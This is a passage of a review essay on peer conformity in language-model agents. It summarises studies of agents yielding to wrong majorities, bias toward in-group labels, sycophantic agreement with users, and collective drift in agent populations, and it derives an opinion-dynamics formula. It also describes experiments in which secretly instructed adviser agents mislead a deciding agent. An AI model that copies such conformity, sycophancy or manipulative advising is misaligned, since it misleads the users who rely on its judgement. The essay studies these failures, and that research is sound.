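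In models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the rate instead rose from 10.4% to 13.5% with one correct peer and was still 11.5% with two. It then fell to 6.0% with three and to 2.9% with four, when the wrong answer no longer had a majority. These models seem to have followed whichever answer most peers gave. This is a poor use of the evidence, because a five-to-two split supports the majority answer much less strongly than seven peers who all agree. Across all 12 models, one correct peer made no significant difference, whereas in Asch's experiments a single ally sharply reduced conformity.

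Visual tasks produced a pattern closer to Asch's. Soffer and colleagues describe experiments by Bellina and colleagues in which even a small share of correct peers reduced conformity, and an equal split nearly eliminated it.

In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) studied a "representative agent" that makes the final decision for a user after consulting five other agents. Some of these advisers tried to answer correctly, while others had secret instructions to argue for a particular wrong answer. The questions came from MMLU-Pro and two other tests, one of social bias and one of whether a model can choose the right software tool.

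Most representative agents coped with one or two misleading advisers, but their accuracy collapsed when there were three. With five, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 12B fell below 10%. An agent that simply counts answers would be expected to show the same collapse at three. If the representative agent and the other two advisers are right, three misleading advisers produce a tie, and a fourth gives the wrong answer a majority.

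The clarity of the evidence also affected how many misleading advisers it took to lower accuracy. In some of the social bias questions, the passage lacked the information needed to identify the person in question, so the correct answer was that nobody could tell. Representative agents kept to that answer when one or two advisers were misleading, but their accuracy fell quickly once a majority were. When the passage did contain the answer, accuracy began to fall with the first misleading adviser, but less steeply. Ko and colleagues conclude that clear evidence offers some protection, though their results suggest that it helps mainly against a majority.

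A representative agent built on a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, was similarly vulnerable. This result may differ from the halved rate in Soffer and colleagues' experiment because the peers there gave only an answer letter, whereas Ko and colleagues' misleading advisers gave reasons. A model that thinks longer may also spend longer on a plausible false argument.

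### Peers with a track record

An agent that has worked with the same peers before can judge them by their record. Weng and colleagues included this situation in BenchForm, a test of 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions. They ran it on 11 models released in 2023 and 2024, so the results are for an older generation of models.

BenchForm has five protocols. In the Raw protocol, the model answers alone. In Correct Guidance, six scripted peers give the right answer before the model responds, and in Wrong Guidance they give a wrong one. In the Trust protocol, the peers are right for several rounds and then wrong in the final round. The Doubt protocol reverses that order. Nobody tells the model who was correct, so it has to judge its peers' record using its own knowledge.

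The conformity rate is again the share of correct answers lost, except under Correct Guidance, where it is the share of wrong answers corrected.

| Model | Correct Guidance | Wrong Guidance | Trust | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 98.7% | 95.3% | 79.4% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2 72B | 56.1% | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12.0% | 9.2% | 15.6% | 73.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 29.0% | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |

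Qwen2 7B accepted nearly everything its peers said in a single round, while Llama 3.1 70B accepted very little, regardless of whether it was true. The difference between the first two columns is a better measure of judgement than either column alone. Qwen2 72B had the largest difference of the four models, correcting more than half of its wrong answers while losing fewer than a third of its correct ones.

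Some models were more likely to accept a wrong answer from peers who had been right before. Llama 3 70B gave up 14.7% of its correct answers to wrong peers in a single round and 44.4% after five rounds in which the peers had been right. Weng and colleagues count both as conformity, but the second is easier to defend, because an agent should give more weight to peers who have been right five times in a row, even though this makes it more likely to follow them when they are wrong. With the same change, Gemma 2 27B's rate fell from 39.7% to 28.4%.

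The study's independence rate is the share of a model's initially correct answers that stay correct under both Trust and Doubt. This rate rose from 19.6% for Qwen2 7B to 57.6% for Qwen2 72B, and it was 56.1% for Llama 3.1 405B. The name is somewhat misleading, because the peers' final answer under Doubt is correct, so a model can pass that half of the test by copying them. Under Trust, a model loses credit for relying on peers it has reason to trust.

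Asking the models to explain their answers gave little insight. Weng and colleagues questioned two of them about 514 answers that had changed in the direction they classed as conformity. Llama 3 70B acknowledged the group's influence in 160 of 254 cases, and Qwen2 72B in 7 of 260. Qwen2 72B had changed its answers too, so its denials are poor evidence that the group had no effect.

### Experts, other models and members of a group

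When peers have no track record, a description of them may indicate how reliable they are. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) told four models that up to nine friends, human experts or other language models had all given the same answer. The yes-or-no questions included one set about short passages and another that required several steps of reasoning. The answer attributed to each source was correct half the time.

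When nine sources were wrong about a passage, the models gave the same wrong answer 36.5% of the time if the sources were experts and 16.0% if they were other models. On the reasoning questions, the figures were 39.0% and 15.5%. Answers from friends had about the same effect as answers from other models.

These percentages include questions that the models would have got wrong anyway. Working alone, they got 10% to 12% of the passage questions wrong, and because each question had only two options, every mistake matched the peer's wrong answer. Subtracting these mistakes leaves an effect of about 5 percentage points for answers attributed to other models and about 25 for answers attributed to experts, a larger relative difference than in the raw percentages.

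Bajaj and Tiganj also measured how the sources changed the probabilities that Llama 3.3 70B assigned to "yes" and "no" on the passage questions. When nine experts gave the wrong answer, the model's odds on that answer typically rose by a factor of about 2,900. The factor was about 40 for nine other models and 10 for nine friends. Nine independent sources that are each right 70% of the time would justify a factor of about 2,050. If these probabilities are a fair guide to the model's confidence, it treated the experts roughly as independent and moderately reliable. That isn't obviously excessive for people described as domain experts, although in this experiment they were no more accurate than chance.

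When one human and one language model disagreed, the four models rarely changed their original answers. When they did change an answer on a passage question, they moved towards the human 91% of the time if the prompt called that person an expert, and 40% of the time if it called the person a friend.

Zhong and colleagues found no such preference, with models giving human and AI advisers almost identical weights in every scenario. However, their prompts described the advisers as equally experienced and stated the same accuracy for both. The two results are consistent if a label matters mainly when a model has to guess how reliable a source is. PsyPost reports that a source's prestige also had an effect in the visual tasks, where "scientists" and "judges" swayed the models more than "kids" or "chatbots".

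Some labels give no reason to expect a difference in accuracy. Soffer and colleagues assigned the target agent to a blue group and described its peers as blue or green, without explaining what the colours meant. Conformity was 16.4% when the wrong majority shared the agent's colour and 4.2% when it did not, compared with 13.3% without labels. They also divided agents by model family and by whether they were human or AI. Averaged over all three divisions, the rates were 16.7% for a majority from the agent's own group and 7.6% for one from the other group.

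The colour result is strong evidence of bias, because the same answer from the same number of peers carried different weight for no relevant reason. A model that discounts another group's answers in this way might also reject correct ones, so the lower rate for that group is not a sign of better judgement. With written reasoning, the gap between the two colours shrank to about 3 percentage points.

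Labels also changed the effect of one correct peer. When a majority from the agent's own group was wrong, a correct peer from the other group raised conformity from 16.7% to 21.4%. When the wrong majority came from the other group, a correct peer from the agent's own group lowered conformity from 7.6% to 5.2%. If an agent used answers only as evidence, a peer's correct answer would never make it more confident in a wrong one, unless it believed that peer was usually wrong. This effect also disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning.

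Safety credentials had a larger effect than group membership. When the prompt described both the target agent and the wrong majority as safety-certified, conformity rose to 23.5%. It reached 35.8% when the one correct peer lacked the certificate. Unlike expertise in the subject, a safety certificate is weak evidence of whether an agent can solve a logic puzzle, so agents have less reason to defer to it.

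The models Soffer and colleagues tested followed a wrong majority 16.4% of the time when it came from their own family, but only 6.9% of the time when it was labelled as GPT models. This preference for a model's own family is harder to defend, because models from one family tend to share training data and methods and so are more likely to make the same mistakes. Agreement from a different family should usually count for more, if its models are equally accurate.

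Ko and colleagues found a similar effect without labels. Misleading advisers were generally more effective when they ran larger models, presumably because they wrote better arguments. In several tasks, however, advisers running Qwen2.5 14B misled Qwen representatives more than advisers running GPT-4o did. The researchers suggest that a model is more easily persuaded by arguments from a model with a similar style.

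Ko and colleagues had one misleading adviser defend its answer in anything from one sentence to three paragraphs, and the representative agent became less accurate as the argument grew longer. Longer arguments may also contain more claims, so the experiment doesn't show that length alone persuaded the agent. Giving more weight to the extra claims would have been reasonable if they had been true, but the agent failed to detect that they were false. Arguments that stressed logic or the speaker's credibility could also sway the agent, although the effect varied with the task and the model.

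## Facts compared with opinions and preferences

Agents might conform more on opinions than on facts, because they have no known truth to check an opinion against and so may have less reason to keep it. Or they might conform less, because a peer's opinion is weaker evidence than a peer's factual answer. A peer who prefers apples to bananas hasn't shown that apples are better. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers need to ask the same models both kinds of question, with the same kind of peers.

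Zhu and colleagues published an early experiment of this type at the 2025 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They tested four small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families. Four question sets had correct answers: MMLU, CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), PopQA (open-ended factual questions) and an object-counting task. Two had none: OpinionQA, which comes from American opinion surveys, and Politiscale, a political questionnaire. Before the model answered, one to nine scripted peers all gave the same answer, which differed from the model's own.

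Llama 3 8B conformed more on all six sets as the number of peers grew. Zhu and colleagues plot the rates for each set in a bar chart but don't give exact figures, so the experiment is stronger evidence that both kinds of question produce conformity than that either kind produces more.

Exact rates would not settle the comparison either, because Zhu and colleagues dropped the factual questions that the model first answered incorrectly but did not filter the other questions. Models tend to be more confident in their correct answers, so this filter removes many of the factual questions on which they would conform most easily.

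Suppose a model conforms on 10% of the questions it answers with high confidence and 60% of those it answers with low confidence, whatever the subject. It has high confidence on 70% of the questions in both a factual test and an opinion survey. On the factual test, it answers 90% of the high-confidence questions and 30% of the low-confidence ones correctly. The filter keeps only the correctly answered questions, so just one in eight of the remaining factual questions is low-confidence. The model then conforms on 16% of the filtered factual questions and 25% of the unfiltered survey questions. It would seem to conform much more on opinions, although the subject made no difference. The question sets also differ in their number of options, which changes how often a model matches its peers by chance.

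Llama 3 8B conformed less in subjects it knew more about. Across the 57 subjects in MMLU, its accuracy and conformity had a correlation of −0.777, so differences in accuracy account statistically for about 60% of the variation in conformity between subjects. Lucky guesses probably contribute to this correlation, since they are more common in subjects the model knows little about. But if conformity varies this much within one factual test, a difference in conformity between a factual test and an opinion survey could easily come from how sure the model was of its answers.

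On MMLU, all four models conformed more when the peers answered in a conversational sentence instead of giving only the answer, and more still when the wording was confident. When the peers sounded unsure, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 conformed less, as they should if they were treating the answers as evidence, but Mistral and Qwen2 conformed more. Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, reduced conformity in all four families.

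Zhu and colleagues also found that the model's attention mechanism gave more weight to the repeated answers in the prompt than to the number of participants. They then replaced the list of answers with a single sentence saying that all the earlier participants had chosen the same option. The models conformed substantially less, even though they had the same information. Part of the effect therefore seems to come from repetition, which could work equally well on a fact or an opinion.

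### Six question sets and one model

*Herd Behavior* (Cho, Guntuku and Ungar, 2025) reports a fuller comparison using GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The researchers kept every question, whether or not the model had answered it correctly, which avoids the filter problem. The agent answered, saw one peer's answer and answered again. The researchers chose the peer's answer from the agent's own ranking of the options. The table shows how often the agent changed its answer.

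| Question set | Average number of options | Peer agrees with the agent | Peer names its second choice | Peer names its last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (factual) | 9.47 | 3% | 51% | 25% |
| GPQA-Diamond (factual) | 4.00 | 5% | 58% | 37% |
| ARC-Challenge (factual) | 4.00 | 1% | 9% | 4% |
| OpinionQA (opinion) | 3.24 | 1% | 61% | 52% |
| GlobalOpinionQA (opinion) | 4.09 | 1% | 69% | 56% |
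| Social IQA (listed as opinion) | 3.00 | 2% | 16% | 9% |

The agent changed its answer more often on the two sets of survey questions than on any factual set. GPQA-Diamond and GlobalOpinionQA are the closest to a fair comparison because they have almost the same number of options. The agent yielded more on GlobalOpinionQA, and the gap was wider when the peer named the option the agent had considered least likely.

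Social IQA doesn't fit this pattern, but it may not belong with the opinion tasks. Its questions about everyday social situations have an answer key, which other researchers use to mark answers right or wrong. The agent's low rate of change on these questions is similar to its rate on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

The agent's confidence could still explain the gap. Cho and colleagues found that the agent changed its answer most often when it had given its own answer a low probability and the peer's answer a high one. They combined all six sets in that analysis, so it doesn't show whether an agent gives up an opinion more readily than a fact it holds with the same confidence. The two science tests, GPQA-Diamond and ARC-Challenge, differed by 49 percentage points when the peer named the agent's second choice, far more than the 11 points between GPQA-Diamond and GlobalOpinionQA.

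In another experiment, Cho and colleagues used only questions where the model gave every option a probability below 80%. Five agents answered 500 such questions from MMLU-Pro and 500 from GlobalOpinionQA, then revised their answers after seeing one another's. This time they changed more of their factual answers (55%) than their opinions (44%).

Confidence may not explain all of the earlier difference, because the arrangement of the peers had also changed. The agents now saw the actual answers of four other agents instead of an opposing answer chosen by the researchers. Five agents' answers scatter more widely across nine or ten answer options than across four, so more agents begin in a minority and have a reason to move. At first, the five agents agreed unanimously on about 13% of the questions in each set. After the exchange, they agreed on 69% of the GlobalOpinionQA questions and 56% of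 the MMLU-Pro questions. Conformity was higher on the factual questions when measured by changed answers, but higher on the opinion questions when measured by unanimous groups.

### Reasons, headcounts and status

Agents might yield for different reasons on factual and opinion questions, even if they yield equally often overall. Cho and colleagues varied how many peers agreed and disagreed with the agent, and whether the peers explained their answers. Without explanations, the agent changed 21% to 22% of its answers on the factual sets and 27% to 30% on the opinion sets, depending on how the prompt listed the peers. With explanations, it changed 30% on both. Explanations therefore made peers more persuasive on factual questions but made little difference on opinion questions.

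Headcounts, by contrast, were more strongly correlated with changes of answer on opinions than on facts. When the prompt gave the percentage of peers behind each answer, the correlation between changing an answer and the agent's lead in supporters was −0.37 on facts and −0.56 on opinions. One explanation is that an agent can check an argument about a fact against what it knows, but on a question of opinion it must rely mainly on the number of supporters. But the factual sets also include many easy questions on which the agent hardly ever changed its answer, which would weaken the correlation for facts in any case.

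Describing the peer's education also had different effects on factual and opinion questions. When told that the peer's highest qualification was a high school diploma, the agent changed fewer answers on MMLU-Pro than when it knew nothing about the peer (44% against 51%). On OpinionQA it changed more (71% against 61%), and a graduate degree raised the figure to 76%. A degree is poor evidence about which policy somebody else should prefer, though it may be relevant to a science question.

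On the survey questions, employers were slightly less persuasive than employees, with 71% against 74% on OpinionQA and 77% against 79% on GlobalOpinionQA. They should have been more persuasive if the agent yielded on opinions out of deference to rank. On MMLU-Pro, employers were more persuasive, with 57% against 53%. Cho and colleagues found these small gaps statistically significant.

### What a broader benchmark adds

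*LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025) introduces KAIROS, a benchmark built around a simulated quiz. It covers more types of task, but none involve opinions. Its 3,000 questions test reasoning, knowledge, common sense and creativity, and all have an answer key. The common sense category includes Social IQA. In the creativity questions, a model has to solve a lateral-thinking puzzle or judge whether a practical problem has a solution, but never has to produce ideas of its own.

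A model first answers alone. It then receives the question again with the answers of three to six peers and a record of four earlier rounds, in which the peers agreed with it to varying degrees. Some peers support its answer and others oppose it. Song and colleagues report the relative change in accuracy, so a fall from 50% to 45% counts as a 10% fall.

For the five models without further training, accuracy fell by an average of 3.8% on knowledge, 6.6% on reasoning, 9.8% on common sense and 10.7% on creativity. Song and colleagues describe creativity as the least affected category, with a fall of 8.2%, because their averages include versions of the models that they had trained further. Results also varied widely between individual models. On creativity, the smallest Qwen model improved by 4.6% and the largest lost 23.1%. Because the ranking of tasks depends so heavily on the choice of models,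 it can't show that one kind of question is inherently more open to influence. The measure also combines harmful and beneficial adoption, so a small change may hide many cases of both.

None of these experiments changes only the type of question. Zhu and colleagues filtered only the factual questions, Cho and colleagues did not match both the number of options and the agent's confidence at once, and KAIROS has no opinion questions. A cleaner experiment could use the same survey item twice, asking the agent which option it prefers and, separately, which option most respondents in a particular country chose. The wording and options would be nearly identical, but only the second question would have a correct answer. The researcher would still need to select items on which the agent was about equally confident in both versions.

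### Adding a devil's advocate

Janis's work on groupthink suggested having one member argue against the group as a remedy. Zhu and colleagues adapted this by adding a peer who gave a wrong answer that differed from the majority's. On MMLU, this devil's advocate greatly reduced conformity in Gemma 2 and Llama 3. It made less difference to Mistral and Qwen2, which had conformed less to begin with. The models could not have improved by copying the dissenter, because its answer was also wrong.

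With Llama 3 8B, the devil's advocate reduced conformity about as much on OpinionQA as on factual questions. But Allen and Levine found that dissent reduced people's conformity more on facts than on opinions. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a model learns opinions from its training text much as it learns facts, and so may treat the two alike.

The similarity has simpler explanations. A dissenter interrupts a run of identical answers, and the experiment with the single summary sentence suggests that the repetition itself increases conformity. The number of options may also have contributed. When a question has only two options, a peer who disagrees with the majority has to agree with the target agent, and so becomes an ally. OpinionQA questions average just over three options, so some of the dissenters may have been allies.

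Having one correct peer may not help every model. Soffer and colleagues found no significant effect across 12 models when they replaced one of seven wrong peers with a correct one.

Zhu and colleagues also tried the remedy on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. They took trivia questions that Llama 3 8B could answer and had the user say they believed a wrong answer. The instruction-tuned model agreed with the user 25.2% of the time, but 12.4% when the user's message also mentioned another wrong answer. For the version without instruction tuning, the rate fell from 63.2% to 41.4%. The extra option may have worked by making the user less convincing, since a user who believes the answer must be one of two things sounds less certain than one who names a single answer.

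The majority was always wrong on the factual questions, so these tests don't show how much harm a devil's advocate might do when the majority is right. In that case, an agent that would have corrected its mistake might keep it after seeing the group divided. On opinion questions, a devil's advocate is useful if the outcome should reflect what the agents would have answered separately, but gets in the way if they only need to agree on an answer.

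### A vote about fruit

Bito and colleagues tested only a matter of taste, in the vote between a banana and an apple described earlier. In the prompt, they told the agent that it was in a meeting of 20 people, that it had a "private preference" for one fruit, and that all the colleagues it had consulted wanted the other. They also ran the vote with the fruits swapped and averaged the results, so that a model's existing bias toward one fruit would not be counted as conformity.

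The researchers tested the effect of publicity by changing one sentence, which described the ballot as either secret or recorded under the agent's name. When four colleagues opposed the agent, four of the six models conformed more in the named vote than in the secret one. The colleagues' preferences were the same in both versions, so an agent that wanted to give them the fruit they liked had the same reason to vote for it in secret. Neither information nor consideration for the group therefore explains the increase.

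The models reacted to different social cues, so a model that resists one kind of social pressure may still yield to another. GPT-5.1 barely responded when the vote was named, but it conformed much more when it was also told that the vote would count in its performance review. Four models conformed more when they would keep working with the same colleagues. Llama 3.1 70B could not conform any more, because it already voted with its colleagues every time in the named vote. Llama 3.1 8B responded to none of these cues, or even to being told that its colleagues had seen the room.

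Bito and colleagues then gave the agent an invented record of earlier meetings in which the others had repeatedly backed one speaker. Four models became more likely to vote for that speaker's fruit than for the fruit of someone absent from the record. The researchers also tested a newcomer wearing the same shirt colour as the popular speaker. Three models followed this newcomer more often than a newcomer in a different colour, one model did so less often, and two never followed either. Any increase is hard to defend, because shirt colour is irrelevant to which fruit suits the room.

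These results show that a description of the social setting can change a model's vote. They are weaker evidence about how a model gives up its own view, because the prompt supplied the agent's preference for the apple, and an agent may abandon an assigned preference more easily than an answer it has produced itself. The conformity rates therefore can't be compared with those of Zhu and colleagues, who began with each model's own answer. Three of the six models ran at temperature 0 and two at 0.1, so the 120 repetitions of each condition are better evidence of the effect of that exact wording than of how the model would respond to different wording.

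The model may also be imitating its training text, which presumably contains many accounts of employees who go along with their colleagues when a vote is public or a review is approaching. The performance review prompt contains no statement that agreement will be rewarded, so that assumption has to come from the model. In the experiments described above, gpt-oss-120B did not follow a wrong majority until the prompt named Asch's study, which makes this explanation more plausible.

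It is hard to design a test that separates role-play from a wish for approval, since every social consequence reaches the model as a description. The distinction may not matter much to someone running a group of agents, because if attaching names to votes changes them, the group's decision can change whatever the reason.

### Inside the model

Bito and colleagues looked for a difference between normative and informational influence in the internal workings of Llama 3.1 70B. A language model processes a prompt in successive layers, and its state at each layer is a long list of numbers, called a vector. The researchers recorded this state just before the model began its answer, and calculated how a condition altered it:

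Change in state = state with the condition − state without the condition

They did this for the named vote and for the information that the colleagues had seen the room. They compared the directions of the two changes using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. The similarity was negative up to about the 25th layer and rose sharply in the last five. The researchers attribute this rise to the final processing of the output. They tentatively suggest that the model may represent the two kinds of influence differently in the early layers.

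This comparison can't yet support much. Each change in state reflects every difference between two prompts. One pair differed in a sentence about ballots and the other in a sentence about walls and lighting. Sentences on such different subjects might change a model's state in different directions even if neither affected its vote. A useful check would be to compare the vectors for the named vote and the performance review. If the vectors represent normative influence, those two should resemble each other more than either resembles the vector for the information about the room.

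### The direction of the pressure

Opinions also differ from one another. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, compared values, beliefs, attitudes, opinions and intentions, mainly using green energy as the example. Agents in a simulated network answered yes or no to questions such as whether they personally valued promoting it. Each agent then received a prompt with its previous answer and the percentage of its peers who disagreed, and gave a final answer.

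Whether agents' values were harder to change than their opinions and intentions, as psychological theory suggested, depended on the direction of the pressure. Agents that had said yes to a core value tended to keep that answer when opposed, but agents that had said no were easily moved to yes. The pattern was reversed for attitudes.

The model's own bias could cause part of this. A model that already favours green energy is easier to push towards endorsing it than towards rejecting it. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) describe the same two forces, the pull of the majority and a model's bias towards certain positions, in whole populations of agents. Experimenters who only push agents towards views they already favour will overestimate how readily the agents conform.

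Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also found that few agents changed their answer when disagreement was low, but many did once it passed a threshold. The threshold for Gemini 1.5 Flash was more than 70% of peers disagreeing, whereas GPT-4o mini switched when only a minority disagreed. A researcher who tested both models only with 60% of peers opposed would find GPT-4o mini highly conformist and Gemini 1.5 Flash quite independent, although unanimous peers could move both. Comparing facts with opinions at a single level of disagreement could mislead in the same way.

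### Opinions in open discussion

The experiments described so far limit peers to short, mostly scripted answers. *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation* (Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney, 2024) studies agents that discuss freely. The researchers put agents in groups of five, gave each agent a nationality and asked questions about international relations from GlobalOpinionQA. The agents ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, and answered privately before and after the discussion. The researchers excluded agents whose first answers did not fit the survey results for their country.

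In the debates, an agent that began alone against four others changed its private answer 53% of the time, compared with 46% for members of the four-agent majority and 29% for agents in groups that had agreed unanimously from the start. Only about half of the lone dissenters who changed their answer adopted the group's final position. About 16% of the final private answers matched neither the agents' first answers nor anything said in the debate. Much of the movement may have been ordinary instability rather than conformity, and there was no control without peers to test this.

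Baltaji and colleagues also looked for agents that said one thing in the discussion and another in private, which in people is a sign of normative influence. Lone dissenters who ended with their original opinion expressed a different one during the debate 43% of the time. But the figure was 56% for majority members who kept their opinion, and 71% in the unanimous groups, where no agent had a different view to yield to. The measure therefore doesn't isolate pressure from a majority. Some of the apparent differences may also be mistakes in the automatic summaries of what the agents said, as Baltaji and colleagues acknowledge.

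The first speaker often changed its position after learning only which nationalities were taking part. This is not conformity in the sense used here, because the agent had seen no answers. It could still bias the group, since first speakers had an outsized influence on the final decision. An agent that knows its peers' nationalities can guess their views on international politics far better than their answers to a chemistry question, so on matters of opinion, peers may influence an agent before any of them has spoken.

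## Contested opinions in large groups of agents

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers chose the peers' answers in advance. In a group of interacting agents, an agent that changes its answer also changes what the next agent sees. If a few agents join the majority, later agents see a larger majority, and more may join. A group can become almost unanimous this way and remain so, even on a view the same agents would have moved away from if they had started evenly divided.

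De Marzo and colleagues studied this process with nine models and 100 pairs of opposing positions. Most pairs were political, such as "globalism" and "nationalism", but six were everyday preferences, such as pizza or pasta. In the main simulations, 50 copies of one model each started with one of the two positions. At every step, the researchers picked one agent at random, showed it the positions of the other 49 and asked which position it wanted to support. The agent then took the position it named. It had no memory of earlier steps, and the prompt did not tell it its own current position.

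### The majority's pull and the model's lean

The researchers describe the state of a group by its collective opinion:

m = (Nₐ − N_b) / N

Here Nₐ and N_b are the numbers of agents holding positions A and B, and N is the size of the group. The value of m is 1 if every agent holds A, −1 if every agent holds B, and 0 if the group is evenly split. When 45 of 50 agents hold B, m is −0.8.

De Marzo and colleagues then measured how often an agent chose A at different values of m. The same formula fitted almost all the models and topics well:

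P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

The tanh function is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, so the probability of choosing A rises from near 0 to near 1 as A gains supporters. The number β measures how strongly the majority influences each agent. At β = 0 the agents choose at random, and at higher values they follow the majority more consistently. The number h measures the model's own preference. If h is positive, the agent favours A when the others are evenly split, and it favours B only when m falls below −h.

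The table shows the formula's results for two hypothetical models that are subject to the same pull (β = 2) but lean towards A to different degrees.

| Share of agents holding A | Chance of choosing A with a lean of 0.1 | Chance of choosing A with a lean of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3% | 8% |
| 10% | 6% | 17% |
| 20% | 12% | 31% |
| 30% | 23% | 50% |
| 40% | 40% | 69% |
| 50% | 60% | 83% |

Position A tends to gain supporters when the chance of choosing it is higher than the share of agents that already hold it, and to lose them when the chance is lower. With a lean of 0.1, a group that starts with 30% holding A will lose most of those supporters, because each updated agent chooses A only 23% of the time. The decline stops when about 3.5% of the agents hold A, or roughly two in a group of 50. But if the same group starts evenly split, A grows until about 99% hold it. The tipping point is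 a starting share of about 40%.

With a lean of 0.4, the chance of choosing A is higher than A's current share in every row, so even a group that starts with no supporters of A will drift to it.

These two models would both seem extremely conformist in a test with one unanimous majority. Facing 49 peers who all hold B, the first would choose B 97% of the time and the second 92%. But only the first could keep a whole group on the position it leans against, so a single conformity rate is a poor guide to what a population will do.

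### When a contrary majority lasts

The limit on the lean follows from the formula. If A counts as 1 and B as −1, an agent that chooses A with probability P has an average opinion of 2P − 1, which equals tanh[β(m + h)]. The group stops drifting when this average matches its current collective opinion:

m = tanh[β(m + h)]

With β = 2 and h = 0.1, three values of m satisfy this equation. Two are the settled states, at 0.97 and −0.93, and the third is the tipping point, at −0.20. As the lean towards A increases, the settled state on B's side and the tipping point move closer together. They meet at a critical lean, h_c, and beyond it neither exists.

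When they meet, the curve tanh[β(m + h)] just touches the straight line m, so the two have the same slope there. The line has a slope of 1 and the curve has a slope of β(1 − m²), which gives:

β(1 − m²) = 1, so m = −s, where s = √(1 − 1/β)

Putting m = −s back into the first equation gives −s = tanh[β(h_c − s)]. Solving this for the lean, with artanh as the inverse of tanh, gives the limit:

h_c = s − artanh(s)/β

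The formula applies only when β is above 1. With a weaker pull, the curve is never steep enough to sustain a majority that goes against the lean, however small the lean is.

For β = 2, s is about 0.707 and artanh(s) is about 0.881, so the limit h_c is 0.707 − 0.881/2, or about 0.27. The majority can therefore override a lean of 0.1 for a long time, but not one of 0.4. If β doubles to 4, h_c rises to about 0.54, and the majority can also override a lean of 0.4 for a long time.

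A contrary majority below the limit lasts a long time but can end, because the agents choose with some randomness and a run of unlikely choices could carry the group past the tipping point. With β = 2 and a lean of 0.1, A's support in a group of 50 would have to rise by chance from about two agents to about 20.

### One model on two topics

In groups of Gemma 3 27B agents, a large enough starting majority could overturn the group's usual preference on one topic but not on another. From an even start, the groups consistently moved towards "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification". When 40 of the 50 agents started on "biological sex classification", runs ended on either side, and when 45 did, almost every run ended on that position. On energy sources, however, the groups returned to "renewable energy" over "fossil fuels" even when almost all the agents started on fossil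 fuels. The outcome also depends on the model, since groups of Llama 3.1 8B agents returned to gender self-identification from every starting split.

De Marzo and colleagues calculated the share of pairs that fell below the limit for each of nine models. It was over 60% for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 mini, which they call ChatGPT. To test the prediction, they chose 20 pairs at random for each model and started ten groups per pair with 95% of the agents on the side the model leaned against. The calculated limit correctly separated the pairs on which groups stayed on that side from those on which they returned to the side the model favoured. Some populations also kept a contrary view after the committed agents that had pushed them towards it left.

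The percentages depend more than the mechanism does on the choice of pairs and the wording of the prompt. The list of 100 pairs contains near-duplicates, including two on assisted dying and several on gun ownership, so 60% of the pairs is not the same as 60% of separate topics. De Marzo and colleagues tried five versions of the prompt with three models. The S-shaped curve appeared every time, but the estimates of β and h shifted enough that the wording could determine whether a pair was vulnerable.

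Larger models tended to have a higher β than smaller ones from the same family, although the difference was pronounced only for Qwen2.5. On questions with correct answers, Soffer and colleagues found the opposite tendency, with more accurate models generally conforming less. Both findings can hold because a capable model can use its knowledge to reject a wrong factual answer, but has no comparable basis for rejecting a political position. A low β may also reflect misreading rather than independence, since a model that misreads a list of 49 names and positions will answer erratically, which the formula records as a weak pull.

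### What counts as the group's own view

De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned when it settles on the opposite of what it would choose from an even start. That doesn't make the outcome wrong, since a reader who favours fossil fuels, or who thinks training has tilted the model politically, might prefer it.

Starting with an even split of opinions is also a questionable way to measure what the agents think. De Marzo and colleagues estimated each model's lean from its answers to prompts that listed other agents' positions, but an agent may lean differently when it sees 25 peers on each side than when it sees none. Their claim that individually aligned agents become collectively misaligned would be stronger if they had compared the groups with agents answering alone.

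A group that starts evenly split still exaggerates its agents' preference. In the example with a lean of 0.1, a 60% chance of choosing A grew into 99% support for it. Both settled states can therefore show collective bias, and someone who saw only the final vote could not tell whether the group had magnified its agents' preference or reversed it.

### How noise and an initial bias affect the outcome

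*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) compared a neutral choice with a socially loaded one. In the neutral task, agents chose between two symbols, such as "O" and "I". In the socially loaded task, they read a short scenario and assigned a job, such as coordinating security or arranging food, to either Jane or John. Neither task had a correct answer. All the agents in a group saw one another's choices and answered again over several rounds.

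Okawa varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model selects its output, and an artificial bias that made the model more likely to produce a particular symbol or name. At low temperatures, even a weak bias made the group nearly unanimous, often within a few rounds. At higher temperatures, the same bias had much less effect. Because Okawa set the bias herself, her results are better evidence that a small initial bias causes a large collective one than a comparison between topics would be.

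Her equation for this process is the same as De Marzo and colleagues', except that it divides both the pull of the majority and the lean by the temperature. Suppose the pull (β) is 2 and the lean is 0.1, as before. If the temperature is four times as high, β falls to 0.5, and the group settles with about 55% on the favoured option instead of 99%.

Okawa then estimated each model's pull and lean from its debates. For most models, the lean was larger when they chose between Jane and John than between symbols, but the pull was similar on both tasks. This suggests that the kind of question may change which way a group goes, and how easily, without making its agents much more or less conformist. The comparison covers only two tasks, both with two options, so it can't establish a general rule.

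Agents usually do no harm by agreeing on a symbol. But if a group repeatedly gives security work to John and catering to Jane, it is discriminating, even though no single assignment can be marked wrong.

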